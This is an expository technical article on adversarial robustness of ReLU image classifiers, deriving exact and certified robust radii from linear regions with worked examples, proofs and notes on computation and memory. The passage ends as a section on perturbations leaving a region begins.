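# Robustness of ReLU networks within and beyond their linear regions, and training penalties that enlarge the regions

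## ReLU networks, linear regions and what a robustness guarantee says

A ReLU network is a neural network that alternates affine maps, which multiply their input by a matrix and add a constant vector, with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. ReLU networks are a standard choice for classifying images. Like most classifiers, they have adversarial examples, which are misclassified inputs that differ from a correctly classified one by a small, deliberately chosen change. A robustness guarantee is a proof that no change up to a stated size will make the network misclassify a particular input.

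Proving that a linear classifier is robust at a given input takes one division per rival class. A ReLU network is linear within each of the many regions that make up its input space, so part of the linear theory carries over. How much carries over depends on the size of the regions, which training can change.

### Scores, perturbations and the robust radius

The input is a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers. For MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits, $d = 784$, one number per pixel. The network computes one score $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$ for each of $K$ classes and predicts the class $c$ with the highest score. The prediction stays the same as long as the score difference $f_c(x) - f_s(x)$ stays positive for each of the $K-1$ other classes $s$.

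An attacker replaces $x$ by $x + \delta$, and the size of the perturbation $\delta$ depends on the norm used to measure it. The $l_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an $l_\infty$ limit of 0.1 lets every pixel change by up to 0.1 at once. The $l_2$ norm is Euclidean length. The $l_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes, so an attacker can use up an $l_1$ limit by changing only one or two pixels. All three belong to the family $\|\delta\|_p = (\sum_i |\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$, with $l_\infty$ as the limit when $p \to \infty$.

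The robust radius at $x$ is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, write it as an optimization problem:

$$r_p(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{s \neq c} f_s(x+\delta) \ge f_c(x+\delta).$$

They also allow the condition that $x+\delta$ be a legitimate input, such as an image with pixel values between 0 and 1. Leaving this condition out gives the attacker more perturbations to choose from, which cannot increase the minimum, so a guarantee that ignores it remains valid. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, set the radius to zero if the network already misclassifies the input.

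### Attacks and certificates

For a neural network, this minimization is typically non-convex, and solving it exactly is NP-hard. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), this is why verification programs either approximate the answer or use much more computation. In practice, two kinds of method bound the robust radius, one from below and the other from above.

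An attack searches for a perturbation that changes the prediction. If it finds one of size 0.3, the robust radius is at most 0.3. If it finds none, the prediction may still not be robust, because a better search might have succeeded. A certificate is a proof that the prediction stays constant on a whole ball around $x$. The radius of that ball, called the certified radius, is a lower bound on the robust radius. Usage varies between communities. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial, uses "verification" for running an external algorithm to assess whether the prediction is robust at an input, and "certification" for having a radius within which robustness holds by construction. The two overlap, because a complete verifier (one that always settles the question) can in principle also produce a radius by repeatedly halving the interval of candidate values.

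Results for a whole test set are usually reported as the robust error at a chosen size $\varepsilon$, which is the share of test inputs that the network either misclassifies or can be made to misclassify by a perturbation no larger than $\varepsilon$. Some papers report its complement, robust accuracy. An attack gives an upper bound on the radius and therefore a lower bound on the robust error, while a certificate gives a lower bound on the radius and an upper bound on the robust error. The upper bound counts every input without a certificate as an error, even though the network may be robust there, and *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) describes how a loose verifier undercounts robust inputs for this reason.

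The gap between the two bounds can be very large. Croce and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST by adversarial training, which uses inputs perturbed by a new attack at each step. Its ordinary test error was 0.82%, and attacks of $l_\infty$ size 0.1 raised the error to 3.0%. Neither of two certification methods certified any of the 1,000 test images. One relaxes each ReLU to a convex set, and the other runs an exact mixed-integer solver with a limit of 120 seconds per image. The true robust error was therefore known only to lie between 3% and 100%, though it was probably closer to 3%.

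### The linear classifier, solved exactly

A linear classifier computes $f(x) = Wx + b$, where row $w_s$ of the matrix $W$ holds the weights of class $s$. Fix a rival class $s$ and put $v = w_c - w_s$. The score difference after a perturbation is

$$f_c(x+\delta) - f_s(x+\delta) = f_c(x) - f_s(x) + \langle v, \delta \rangle,$$

so the attacker's whole influence sits in the inner product $\langle v, \delta\rangle = \sum_i v_i \delta_i$. Hölder's inequality limits it:

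$$|\langle v, \delta\rangle| \le \|v\|_q \, \|\delta\|_p, \qquad \tfrac{1}{p} + \tfrac{1}{q} = 1.$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the dual of $\|\cdot\|_p$. For $p=\infty$, we have $q=1$, and the inequality holds because no $|\delta_i|$ exceeds $\|\delta\|_\infty$, so the sum is at most $\|\delta\|_\infty \sum_i |v_i|$. The case $p=1$ is the same with the roles of $\delta$ and $v$ exchanged. For $1 < p < \infty$, we can scale both vectors to norm one and apply Young's inequality $ab \le a^p/p + b^q/q$ to each pair $|\delta_i|, |v_i|$. Summing over $i$ gives a right-hand side of $1/p + 1/q = 1$.

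The bound would be of limited use if no perturbation reached it, but one always does. For $1 < p < \infty$ it is

$$\delta_i = -\varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(v_i) \, \frac{|v_i|^{q-1}}{\|v\|_q^{q-1}},$$

in agreement with the vector that *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) gives for equality in the dual-norm bound. The three common norms have simple worst cases:

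| Norm of the perturbation | Dual norm of $v$ | Worst perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| $l_\infty$ | $l_1$, the sum of absolute weights | move every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight |
| $l_2$ | $l_2$ | take a step of length $\varepsilon$ in the direction $-v$ |
| $l_1$ | $l_\infty$, the largest absolute weight | spend all of $\varepsilon$ on the coordinate with the largest weight |

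Hence the worst score difference over the ball is exactly the clean difference minus a fixed charge:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \big[f_c(x+\delta) - f_s(x+\delta)\big] = f_c(x) - f_s(x) - \varepsilon \, \|w_c - w_s\|_q.$$

Class $s$ draws level when this reaches zero. The attacker needs only one rival to draw level, so the robust radius is the smallest of the resulting ratios:

$$r_p(x) = \min_{s \neq c} \frac{f_c(x) - f_s(x)}{\|w_c - w_s\|_q}.$$

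Suppose that class A trails the winner by 1 with weight difference $(3, 4)$, and class B trails by 1.5 with weight difference $(6, 8)$. In $l_2$, the ratio of the score difference to the norm of the weight difference is $1/5 = 0.2$ for A and $1.5/10 = 0.15$ for B. The radius is the smaller ratio, 0.15, which comes from B even though B is in third place. One can therefore tell little about robustness from a raw score difference without dividing it by the right norm.

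The choice of norm matters more as the input dimension grows. If all 784 weights of a digit classifier have magnitude $m$, their dual norm is $784m$ for $l_\infty$ perturbations, $28m$ for $l_2$ and $m$ for $l_1$. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) bases its account of adversarial examples on the $l_\infty$ case, where many changes, each too small to notice, add up to one large change in the score. Its logistic regression model, a linear classifier for two classes, had a 1.6% error rate in distinguishing threes from sevens on MNIST. An $l_\infty$ perturbation of 0.25, on pixel values between 0 and 1, raised the error rate to 99%.

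The closed form also simplifies training. With two classes labelled $y = \pm 1$ and a single score $\langle w, x\rangle + b$, common losses have the form $h(y(\langle w,x\rangle + b))$ with $h$ non-increasing, so the attacker maximizes the loss by making its argument as small as possible. By the derivation above,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} h\big(y(\langle w, x+\delta\rangle + b)\big) = h\big(y(\langle w, x\rangle + b) - \varepsilon\|w\|_q\big).$$

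Worst-case training of a binary linear classifier is therefore ordinary training with a dual-norm term inside the loss. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) uses this identity to replace the nested maximization with a single convex problem. Weight decay adds a penalty on large weights to the loss, and that penalty remains however well the model does. As Goodfellow and colleagues point out, the effect of a term inside the loss can fade once the model classifies with enough confidence for $h$ to flatten.

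With three or more classes, the radius formula still holds, but the training formula generally does not. This is because the usual cross-entropy loss depends on all the score differences, and a single perturbation is rarely the worst for every rival class.

When a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, we can scale $w$ and $b$ so that the smallest training margin is 1, since multiplying both by a positive constant changes no decision. Maximizing the radius then means minimizing $\|w\|_q$. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, trace this equivalence to the robust optimization literature. They combine it with known results on optimizers to show that, for separable data and suitable step sizes, gradient descent on a linear model tends toward the classifier with the largest $l_2$ radius, even without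 adversarial training.

The learner's problem can remain hard even when the attacker's problem is solved. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, study gradient descent on the $l_\infty$ version of the loss above, for data that stay separable under every allowed perturbation. They prove that the weights converge in direction to a robust maximum-margin solution for any constant step size. However, they also prove that for any number of steps there is a dataset on which the loss is still a fixed distance from its optimum.

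### Why a ReLU network is linear in pieces

Take a network with one input $x$, two hidden ReLUs and two classes. The ReLUs are $h_1 = \max(0, x)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x-1)$, and the class scores are $f_1 = 2 - h_1 - 3h_2$ and $f_2 = 0$. The score difference $f_1 - f_2$ is 2 below $x=0$, where both ReLUs are off. It is $2 - x$ between 0 and 1, where only the first is on, and $2 - x - 3(x-1) = 5 - 4x$ above 1, where both are on. Its graph is three straight segments that meet without a jump. Other weights would move the segments, but each would still be straight, because a ReLU with a fixed state either passes its input through or outputs zero. Both operations are linear, and any chain of affine maps is affine.

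The list of on/off states at an input is its activation pattern. The example has the patterns off-off, on-off and on-on. Off-on never occurs because $x > 1$ implies $x > 0$. A linear region is a set of inputs that share one pattern, here each of the three intervals. A region boundary is the set of inputs where some ReLU's input is zero, here the points 0 and 1. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two highest scores are equal, here the point $x = 1.25$, which lies inside the third region and not on a region boundary.

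With more inputs, each ReLU in the first layer switches along a hyperplane. A ReLU in a later layer receives a signal that is already piecewise affine, so its switching surface can bend wherever it crosses an earlier one. Within a single region, however, the input to every ReLU is an affine function of $x$, and the requirement that one ReLU keep its state picks out a half-space. The region is the intersection of these half-spaces, one per ReLU, which makes it a polytope. (Strictly, a polytope is bounded, and some regions stretch to infinity; the robustness literature uses the word for both.)

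Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions of "linear region" in use that do not agree. Some count activation patterns and others count pieces of the function. One of their small examples, with two inputs and six ReLUs, has seven activation patterns, two of which occupy only lower-dimensional subsets of the plane, but it computes only three different affine functions. Croce and colleagues define linear regions through the function, but the polytope they compute is that of the activation pattern. From here on, "linear region" means the region of an activation pattern. The affine function can change at the boundary of such a region, but it need not. If the weight on $h_2$ in the one-input example were zero, $x=1$ would still be a region boundary, but the affine function would not change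 there.

The argument requires only that every operation in the network be affine or piecewise affine. It therefore also covers convolutions, residual connections (which add a layer's input back to its output) and leaky ReLU, which gives negative inputs a small slope instead of zero. Max-pooling, which passes on the largest of a group of values, qualifies too, but it adds boundaries where the position of the largest value changes. The theory does not cover networks with smooth activations such as the sigmoid, because in general their scores are not affine on any region of positive size. It also excludes networks with softmax attention, the core operation of transformers, which multiplies signals by exponential functions of other signals. A softmax that only turns the final scores into probabilities does not affect the argument, since it preserves their order.

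Inside one region, a ReLU network is a linear classifier, so the closed-form radius can be computed with the gradient of the score difference in place of $w_c - w_s$. In the one-dimensional example at $x = 1.2$, the score difference is 0.2 and the slope is $-4$, so the formula gives a radius of 0.05, which is correct because the decision boundary is at 1.25. At $x = 0.5$, the difference is 1.5 and the slope is $-1$, so the formula gives 1.5. The true radius is 0.75, because the slope steepens at $x = 1$, before the decision boundary. The formula works at $x = 1.2$ because the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary stays inside the region, which is not the case at $x = 0.5$. How well the formula works for a real network depends on how often this perturbation stays inside the region for real inputs, and the remaining question is whether training can make that happen more often.

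## Computing an exact guarantee inside one linear region

Two distances determine whether the closed-form radius of a linear classifier can be trusted at an input of a ReLU network: the distance from the input to the boundary of its linear region, and the distance from the input to the decision boundary the network would have if that region's affine function held everywhere. Croce and colleagues derived a formula for each and proved what the two distances together guarantee. Both can be computed from one evaluation of the network and some matrix products, without searching over perturbations.

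### The affine map of every neuron

Suppose that the network has $L$ hidden layers, with weight matrices $W^{(1)}, \dots, W^{(L+1)}$ and constant vectors $b^{(1)}, \dots, b^{(L+1)}$. Let $z^{(l)}(x)$ be the vector of numbers that enter the ReLUs of layer $l$, and let $z^{(L+1)}(x)$ be the vector of class scores $f(x)$. For an input $x$, the procedure is:

1. Run the network at $x$ and keep every $z^{(l)}_j(x)$.
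2. Record the activation pattern. For each hidden layer, build a diagonal matrix $\Sigma^{(l)}$ with a 1 in position $j$ if $z^{(l)}_j(x)$ is positive and a 0 if it is negative.
3. Write the input of every neuron, and every score, as an affine function $V^{(l)}x + a^{(l)}$ of the network's input.
4. Compute the region margin $d_B$ from the hidden neurons.
5. Compute the local decision margin $d_D$ from the score differences.

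The affine functions come from a recursion over the layers. It starts with $V^{(1)} = W^{(1)}$ and $a^{(1)} = b^{(1)}$, and continues with

$$V^{(l+1)} = W^{(l+1)}\,\Sigma^{(l)}\,V^{(l)}, \qquad a^{(l+1)} = W^{(l+1)}\,\Sigma^{(l)}\,a^{(l)} + b^{(l+1)}.$$

Inside the region, multiplying by $\Sigma^{(l)}$ has the same effect as applying the ReLUs of layer $l$, so row $V^{(l)}_j$ is the gradient of the neuron's input with respect to the image. In a network with one hidden layer, the hidden rows are the weights, which are the same for every image, so only the rows of the scores depend on the activation pattern. In a deeper network, the rows of the later hidden layers also depend on it.

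Take a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLUs and two classes. The ReLUs receive $z_1 = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$ and $z_2 = 4 - x_1$. The scores are $f_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$ and $f_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) + 2$, so the network predicts class 1 where

$$g = f_1 - f_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) - 2$$

is positive. At the input $(0,0)$, $z_1 = -5$ and $z_2 = 4$, so only the second ReLU is on. The hidden rows are $(3,4)$ and $(-1,0)$. The recursion multiplies the row $(3,4)$ by zero and keeps the other, which gives $f_1 = 4 - x_1$ and $f_2 = 2$. In this region, then, $g = 2 - x_1$.

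### The region margin and the local decision margin

By Hölder's inequality, a perturbation of $l_p$ size $t$ changes the input of neuron $j$ by at most $t\,\|V^{(l)}_j\|_q$, and some perturbation of that size reaches this limit. The neuron's input can therefore first reach zero at the distance $|z^{(l)}_j(x)| / \|V^{(l)}_j\|_q$. The region margin is the smallest of these distances over all hidden neurons:

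$$d_B(x) = \min_{l \le L,\; j} \frac{|z^{(l)}_j(x)|}{\|V^{(l)}_j\|_q}.$$

Some of the hyperplanes in this minimum do not touch the region, because nearer hyperplanes cut them off. Including them does not change the minimum. The ball that extends to the nearest hyperplane lies on the correct side of all the others, so the nearest hyperplane always touches the region.

The local decision margin applies the same division to the score differences, with $c$ the predicted class and $V_s$ short for row $s$ of $V^{(L+1)}$:

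$$d_D(x) = \min_{s \ne c} \frac{f_c(x) - f_s(x)}{\|V_c - V_s\|_q}.$$

Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, derived the same region margin for the $l_2$ norm at about the same time. They wanted networks whose gradients stay constant around an input, because many methods for explaining a prediction rely on the gradient. They point out that this property differs from robustness. A gradient can be constant over a wide neighbourhood and still be so large that a small perturbation changes the prediction. The robustness guarantee therefore depends on $d_D$ as well as $d_B$.

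In the example at $(0,0)$, the first ReLU switches at $l_2$ distance $5/5 = 1$ and the second at distance $4/1 = 4$, so $d_B = 1$. The score difference is 2 and its gradient has norm 1, so $d_D = 2$. At the input $(1.5, -2)$, $z_1 = -8.5$ and $z_2 = 2.5$, so the activation pattern is the same. The two switching distances are 1.7 and 2.5, which gives $d_B = 1.7$, and $d_D$ is only 0.5. Changing the norm requires no new evaluation of the network, since only the norm of each row changes:

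| Input | Norm | $d_B$ | $d_D$ | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | $l_\infty$ | 0.71 | 2 | radius 0.71 certified |
| $(0,0)$ | $l_2$ | 1 | 2 | radius 1 certified |
| $(0,0)$ | $l_1$ | 1.25 | 2 | radius 1.25 certified |
| $(1.5,-2)$ | $l_\infty$ | 1.21 | 0.5 | robust radius is exactly 0.5 |
| $(1.5,-2)$ | $l_2$ | 1.7 | 0.5 | robust radius is exactly 0.5 |
| $(1.5,-2)$ | $l_1$ | 2.13 | 0.5 | robust radius is exactly 0.5 |

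### What the two distances guarantee

The last column of the table follows from the theorem of Croce and colleagues. Suppose that the network predicts class $c$ at $x$ without a tie, and that no ReLU input is exactly zero there. Then:

- If $d_D(x) \le d_B(x)$, the robust radius $r_p(x)$ equals $d_D(x)$.
- If $d_B(x) < d_D(x)$, the robust radius is at least $d_B(x)$, so $d_B(x)$ is a certified radius.

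The proof first shows that no ReLU changes its state under a perturbation $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_p < d_B$. In the first layer, the input of neuron $j$ changes by at most $\|V^{(1)}_j\|_q\|\delta\|_p$. By the definition of $d_B$, this is less than $|z^{(1)}_j(x)|$, so the sign stays the same. If every ReLU before layer $l$ keeps its state, then $V^{(l)}(x+\delta) + a^{(l)}$ still gives the inputs of layer $l$, and the same argument shows that their signs stay the same. By induction, the activation pattern is constant inside the ball of radius $d_B$ around $x$. The scores are therefore affine inside the ball and, by continuity, on its surface too.

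On this ball, the lead of class $c$ over class $s$ is $f_c(x) - f_s(x) + \langle V_c - V_s, \delta\rangle$, which stays positive as long as $\|\delta\|_p < d_D$. A perturbation smaller than both distances therefore cannot change the prediction, so $r_p(x) \ge \min(d_B, d_D)$. If $d_B < d_D$, the certified radius is $d_B$. If $d_D \le d_B$, the bound is exact. For the class $s$ that attains the minimum in $d_D$, equality in Hölder's inequality gives a perturbation of size exactly $d_D$ that makes the affine scores of $c$ and $s$ equal. This perturbation lies within the ball where the affine function and the network agree, so the network's scores also tie. Hence $r_p(x) \le d_D$, which together with the lower bound gives $r_p(x) = d_D$.

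In the example at $(1.5,-2)$, the smallest perturbation moves the input to $(2,-2)$, where $g = 2 - 0 - 2 = 0$. At $(0,0)$, the theorem certifies a radius of 1 but does not relate $d_D = 2$ to the robust radius. A second evaluation of the network, at the nearest point on the local decision hyperplane, can still give an upper bound. That point is $(2,0)$, where the first ReLU has switched on and the true score difference is $2 - 1 - 2 = -1$. The prediction has changed, so the robust radius at $(0,0)$ lies between 1 and 2. If the prediction had stayed the same, the evaluation would have given no upper bound.

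An older theorem already contains the lower bound. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, considered any classifier with continuous gradients. They chose a ball of radius $R$ and took the largest dual norm that the gradient of each score difference reaches on it. The prediction then cannot change within a distance of

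$$\min\left\{ R,\; \min_{s\ne c} \frac{f_c(x) - f_s(x)}{\max_{y \in B_p(x,R)} \|\nabla f_c(y) - \nabla f_s(y)\|_q} \right\}.$$

Their proof integrates the gradient along the straight line from $x$ to $x+\delta$, which also works for a ReLU network inside one linear region. For a general classifier, the difficult part is bounding the largest gradient over the ball. With $R = d_B$, the ReLU network's gradient is constant on the ball, so the expression reduces to $\min(d_B, d_D)$. This bound is exact whenever $d_D \le d_B$.

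Exact values are useful for judging attacks. Croce and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on images of German traffic signs, using a penalty that enlarges the regions. They obtained the exact $l_2$ radius for 12,596 of the 12,630 test images, then ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, which they describe as state of the art, on those 12,596. For 2,330 images, the attack's perturbation was at least 10% larger than the smallest one. The attack took 16,327 seconds, and their computation of the radii took 1,701.

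*Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) measures the algebraic difficulty of projecting an input onto a decision boundary by the number of critical points of the distance. For a ReLU network, that number is one on each activation region, so the nearest-point problem inside a region is as easy as possible by this measure. The difficulty of verifying the whole network therefore comes from the number of regions that matter and how their pieces of the decision boundary fit together.

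### The worst score difference and the worst loss

For a fixed perturbation size, the same argument gives the lowest lead that an attacker can leave the predicted class. If $\varepsilon \le d_B(x)$, then for every rival class $s$

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \big[f_c(x+\delta) - f_s(x+\delta)\big] = f_c(x) - f_s(x) - \varepsilon\,\|V_c - V_s\|_q.$$

The network is robust at $x$ to perturbations of size up to $\varepsilon$ if and only if the right-hand side is positive for every rival class. For $\varepsilon > d_B$, the left-hand side can be larger or smaller than the right-hand side, because the gradient may grow or shrink outside the region.

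This formula settles whether the prediction can change, but it does not give the worst value of the usual training loss. Hein and Andriushchenko write the cross-entropy loss for the true class $y$ in terms of score differences:

$$\mathcal{L}(y, f(x)) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{s \ne y} e^{-(f_y(x) - f_s(x))}\Big).$$

Each term in the sum grows as the lead over one rival shrinks. Replacing every lead by its worst value therefore gives an upper bound for $\varepsilon \le d_B$:

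$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(y, f(x+\delta)) \;\le\; \log\Big(1 + \sum_{s \ne y} e^{-(f_y(x) - f_s(x)) + \varepsilon\|V_y - V_s\|_q}\Big).$$

As with a linear classifier, the bound is exact for two classes but usually not for more. Suppose two rival classes each trail by 1, and the gradients of the leads over them are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ in $l_2$, a step to the left cuts the lead over one rival to 0.5 but raises the lead over the other to 1.5. The bound uses a lead of 0.5 over both. The loss is 0.55 without a perturbation and 0.60 under the worst one, while the bound is 0.79.

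For the $l_1$ norm, one can do better by checking the corners of the ball instead of using a dual-norm formula. Inside the region, the cross-entropy is a convex function of $\delta$, so it attains its maximum over an $l_1$ ball at a corner. An $l_1$ ball in $d$ dimensions has only $2d$ corners, each of which changes one coordinate by $\pm\varepsilon$. For an MNIST image, evaluating the loss at 1,568 points therefore gives the exact worst case. The $l_\infty$ ball has $2^d$ corners, so this approach is infeasible there.

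*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) gives an exact result for a different loss, the size of the change in the whole score vector. Inside the region this change is $V^{(L+1)}\delta$, so its largest size over a ball that lies inside the region is $\varepsilon$ times the operator norm of $V^{(L+1)}$, the size of the largest output the matrix produces from an input of size 1. The paper proves that for such a ball, adversarial training on this loss is equivalent to a penalty on the operator norm, in the limit where the attack takes infinitely large steps before projecting back onto the ball.

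Even for an affine network, the exact expression may be hard to evaluate. The operator norm is the largest singular value of the matrix if both the perturbation and the change in scores are measured in $l_2$, and the largest $l_1$ norm of a row if both are measured in $l_\infty$. But computing it is NP-hard for $l_\infty$ perturbations when the change in scores is measured in $l_1$ or $l_2$. The certificate is easy to compute because it needs only one number per rival, the lead over that rival.

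### Gradients from forward passes

Computing the region margin $d_B$ requires the gradient of every hidden neuron. The local decision margin requires only the gradients of the score differences, which take $K-1$ backward passes, or nine for ten classes. Almost all of the computation for the guarantee therefore goes into $d_B$.

For fully connected layers, the recursion for $V^{(l)}$ is a good way to compute the rows. For convolutions it is wasteful, because it requires writing each layer as a large explicit matrix. Lee and colleagues avoid this by running the network itself. They first evaluate it at $x$ to get the activation pattern, and then freeze every ReLU in its recorded state. The frozen network is affine on the whole input space and agrees with the real one inside the region. If it maps the zero vector to the neuron inputs $\hat z(0)$ and the $k$-th unit vector $e_k$ to $\hat z(e_k)$,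 then for every neuron

$$\frac{\partial z^{(l)}_j}{\partial x_k} = \hat z^{(l)}_j(e_k) - \hat z^{(l)}_j(0).$$

A batch of the zero vector and all $d$ unit vectors therefore gives every gradient in $d+1$ parallel forward passes. The pass with the zero vector also gives the offsets $a^{(l)}$.

The ReLUs must stay frozen because the zero vector and the unit vectors are usually in other regions. In the example network at $(1,1)$, both ReLUs are on and $g = 7 - 4x_1 - 4x_2$. At the zero vector, the frozen network correctly returns 7, but the real network returns 2 because its first ReLU is off.

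Lee and colleagues timed the method while training a network with four hidden layers of 300 neurons on MNIST, with a penalty that uses all 1,200 gradients. A training step took 312 milliseconds with ordinary backpropagation, which handles the neurons one after another, and 27 milliseconds with forward passes, which is about 12 times faster. A step without the penalty took 1.3 milliseconds. Their operation count implies a much larger speedup, with 8 matrix operations for the forward passes against 6,000 for backpropagation in a network of this shape, but it assumes that running operations in parallel adds no time.

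The amount of computation still grows with the number of input values, $d$, which is about 268,000 for colour images of 299 by 299 pixels. Lee and colleagues considered exact region margins infeasible to compute at that size without a cluster of GPUs, so they estimated the stability of the gradients by sampling instead.

### Memory

The matrices $V^{(l)}$ have one entry for each pair of hidden unit and input coordinate. With 1,024 hidden units and 784 inputs, this is 802,816 entries, or about 3 megabytes at four bytes each. If all the units are in the first hidden layer, the matrix is $W^{(1)}$, and one copy is enough for all images. Croce and colleagues also used a network that spreads 1,024 units over ten layers, with 124 of them in the first. The other 900 units need about 706,000 new entries for each image.

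Convolutional networks have many more units. For CIFAR-10, whose 32 by 32 colour images have 3,072 input values, Croce and colleagues used a small network with two convolutional layers of 16 and 32 filters. Each convolutional layer halves the width and height, which gives $16 \cdot 16 \cdot 16 = 4{,}096$ and $32 \cdot 8 \cdot 8 = 2{,}048$ units. A fully connected layer adds 100 units, for 6,244 in total. The full set of rows has $6{,}244 \cdot 3{,}072 \approx 19.2$ million entries per image, or 77 megabytes. A batch of 128 images, the size Croce and colleagues used for training, would need 9.8 gigabytes for these rows alone. Lee and colleagues ran their experiments on a GPU with 12 gigabytes of memory.

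Only about 1.1 million of these 19.2 million entries can be nonzero. With 4-by-4-pixel filters, a unit in the first convolutional layer depends on at most 48 input values, and a unit in the second on at most 300.

Evaluating a finished network doesn't require storing the rows. The unit vectors can be fed in small groups while keeping a running value for each neuron: the sum of absolute derivatives for $l_\infty$ perturbations, the sum of squares for $l_2$, or the largest absolute value for $l_1$. Memory then depends on the group size, although the number of forward passes stays the same. Training is more demanding because backpropagation through the norms needs the intermediate results. Lee and colleagues make training less demanding by sampling a few input coordinates at random, but a certificate can't rely on this sampling because it can underestimate the norm and so overstate the distance.

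### Limits on pixel values

The formulas for $d_B$ and $d_D$ ignore the limits on pixel values, usually 0 and 1, so the guarantee can be smaller than necessary.

With the limits included, the problem is to find the distance from $x$ to the part of each hyperplane inside the box $[0,1]^d$. Hein and Andriushchenko solve it in $O(d \log d)$ time for the three common norms. For $l_\infty$, all coordinates move by the same amount $t$ in the direction that brings the neuron's input closer to zero, and a coordinate that reaches the edge of the box stops there. The distance is the smallest $t$ that brings the input to zero. The input is piecewise linear in $t$, with a bend wherever a coordinate stops, so this $t$ can be found by sorting the stopping points and scanning through them. For $l_2$, each coordinate moves in proportion to its weight until it reaches the edge. For $l_1$, the coordinate with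 the largest weight moves first until it reaches its limit, followed by the others in order of decreasing weight. If the input still hasn't reached zero when every coordinate is at its limit, the hyperplane does not meet the box, and the distance is infinite.

In the example at $(0,0)$, the smallest $l_1$ perturbation that switches on the first ReLU raises $x_2$ to 1.25. With both inputs limited to $[0,1]$, $x_2$ can only rise to 1, which contributes 4 of the 5 units required to switch it on. Raising $x_1$ by one third contributes the other unit, so the $l_1$ region margin increases from 1.25 to 1.33.

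The theorem still holds with these larger distances because the straight line from $x$ to any other point of the box stays inside the box. If a ReLU switched along this line, the first switch would happen on one of the hyperplanes and inside the box, so it would be at least the box-constrained region margin away from $x$.

Croce and colleagues report that the limits improve their lower bounds by 20% on average, and that this sometimes decides whether an image gets an exact radius or only a lower bound. The limits add little computation because the unconstrained distance is never larger than the constrained one. The method sorts the neurons by unconstrained distance and solves the constrained problem in that order. It can stop once the smallest constrained distance so far is below the next unconstrained one, because no remaining neuron can have a smaller constrained distance.

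### Zero rows, max-pooling and unnecessary boundaries

The formula for $d_B$ divides by the norm of a row, which can be zero. This happens in deeper layers when all the neurons that feed a neuron are off. The neuron's input is then constant throughout the region, so there is no hyperplane to cross and the distance is infinite. If the constant is zero, as happens in networks without constant terms, the formula gives 0/0. Such a neuron outputs zero whether it is on or off, as long as the earlier neurons don't change state, so one can leave it out of the minimum.

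Two score rows can also be equal, which makes one of the terms in $d_D$ infinite. In the example at $(5,-4)$, both ReLUs are off and $g = -2$ on the whole region. Class 2 therefore wins by a constant amount, so $d_D$ is infinite and the certified radius is $d_B = 1$ in $l_2$.

If a ReLU's input is exactly zero and its row is nonzero, the network input lies on a region boundary. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025), which uses the same affine maps to prove that control systems stay safe, counts such a neuron as both active and inactive. With either choice, $d_B = 0$, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

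Max-pooling adds boundaries that can be handled the same way. Lee and colleagues show that pooling a group of $N$ values adds $N-1$ linear conditions, one for each member that could overtake the current largest. The distance to each boundary is the difference between the two values divided by the dual norm of the difference between their rows, the same form as a term of $d_D$. If the pooling follows a ReLU and the whole group is off, all the differences are zero, and these conditions can be skipped because the output is zero whichever member is selected. Each extra condition can only reduce $d_B$, so Lee and colleagues recommend average-pooling or convolutions with larger strides, which add none. They replaced the max-pooling layer in their residual network for this reason.

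Finally, $d_B$ counts region boundaries even where the affine function does not change. Lee and colleagues define a complete linear region as a maximal connected set of inputs with the same gradient, and $d_B$ is only a lower bound on the distance to its boundary. If a neuron feeds only neurons that are off in the next layer, switching it changes the activation pattern but not the affine function, at least until one of those later neurons turns on. The theorem remains correct, but its radius cannot extend past the boundary where the first neuron switches.

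The computation of $d_B$ can ignore a neuron in the last hidden layer if it has the same outgoing weight to every class, because the neuron then shifts all the scores equally and cannot affect the prediction. This shortcut does not work in general for earlier layers, because the formulas for later neurons rely on the earlier ones keeping their recorded states.

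## What goes wrong when a perturbation leaves the region

In the previous section's example network, class 1 leads class 2 by $g = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) - 2$, with $z_1 = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$ and $z_2 = 4 - x_1$. At $(0,0)$, the $l_2$ region margin is 1 and the local decision margin is 2, so the robust radius lies between 1 and 2. The network is small enough to compute the radius exactly.

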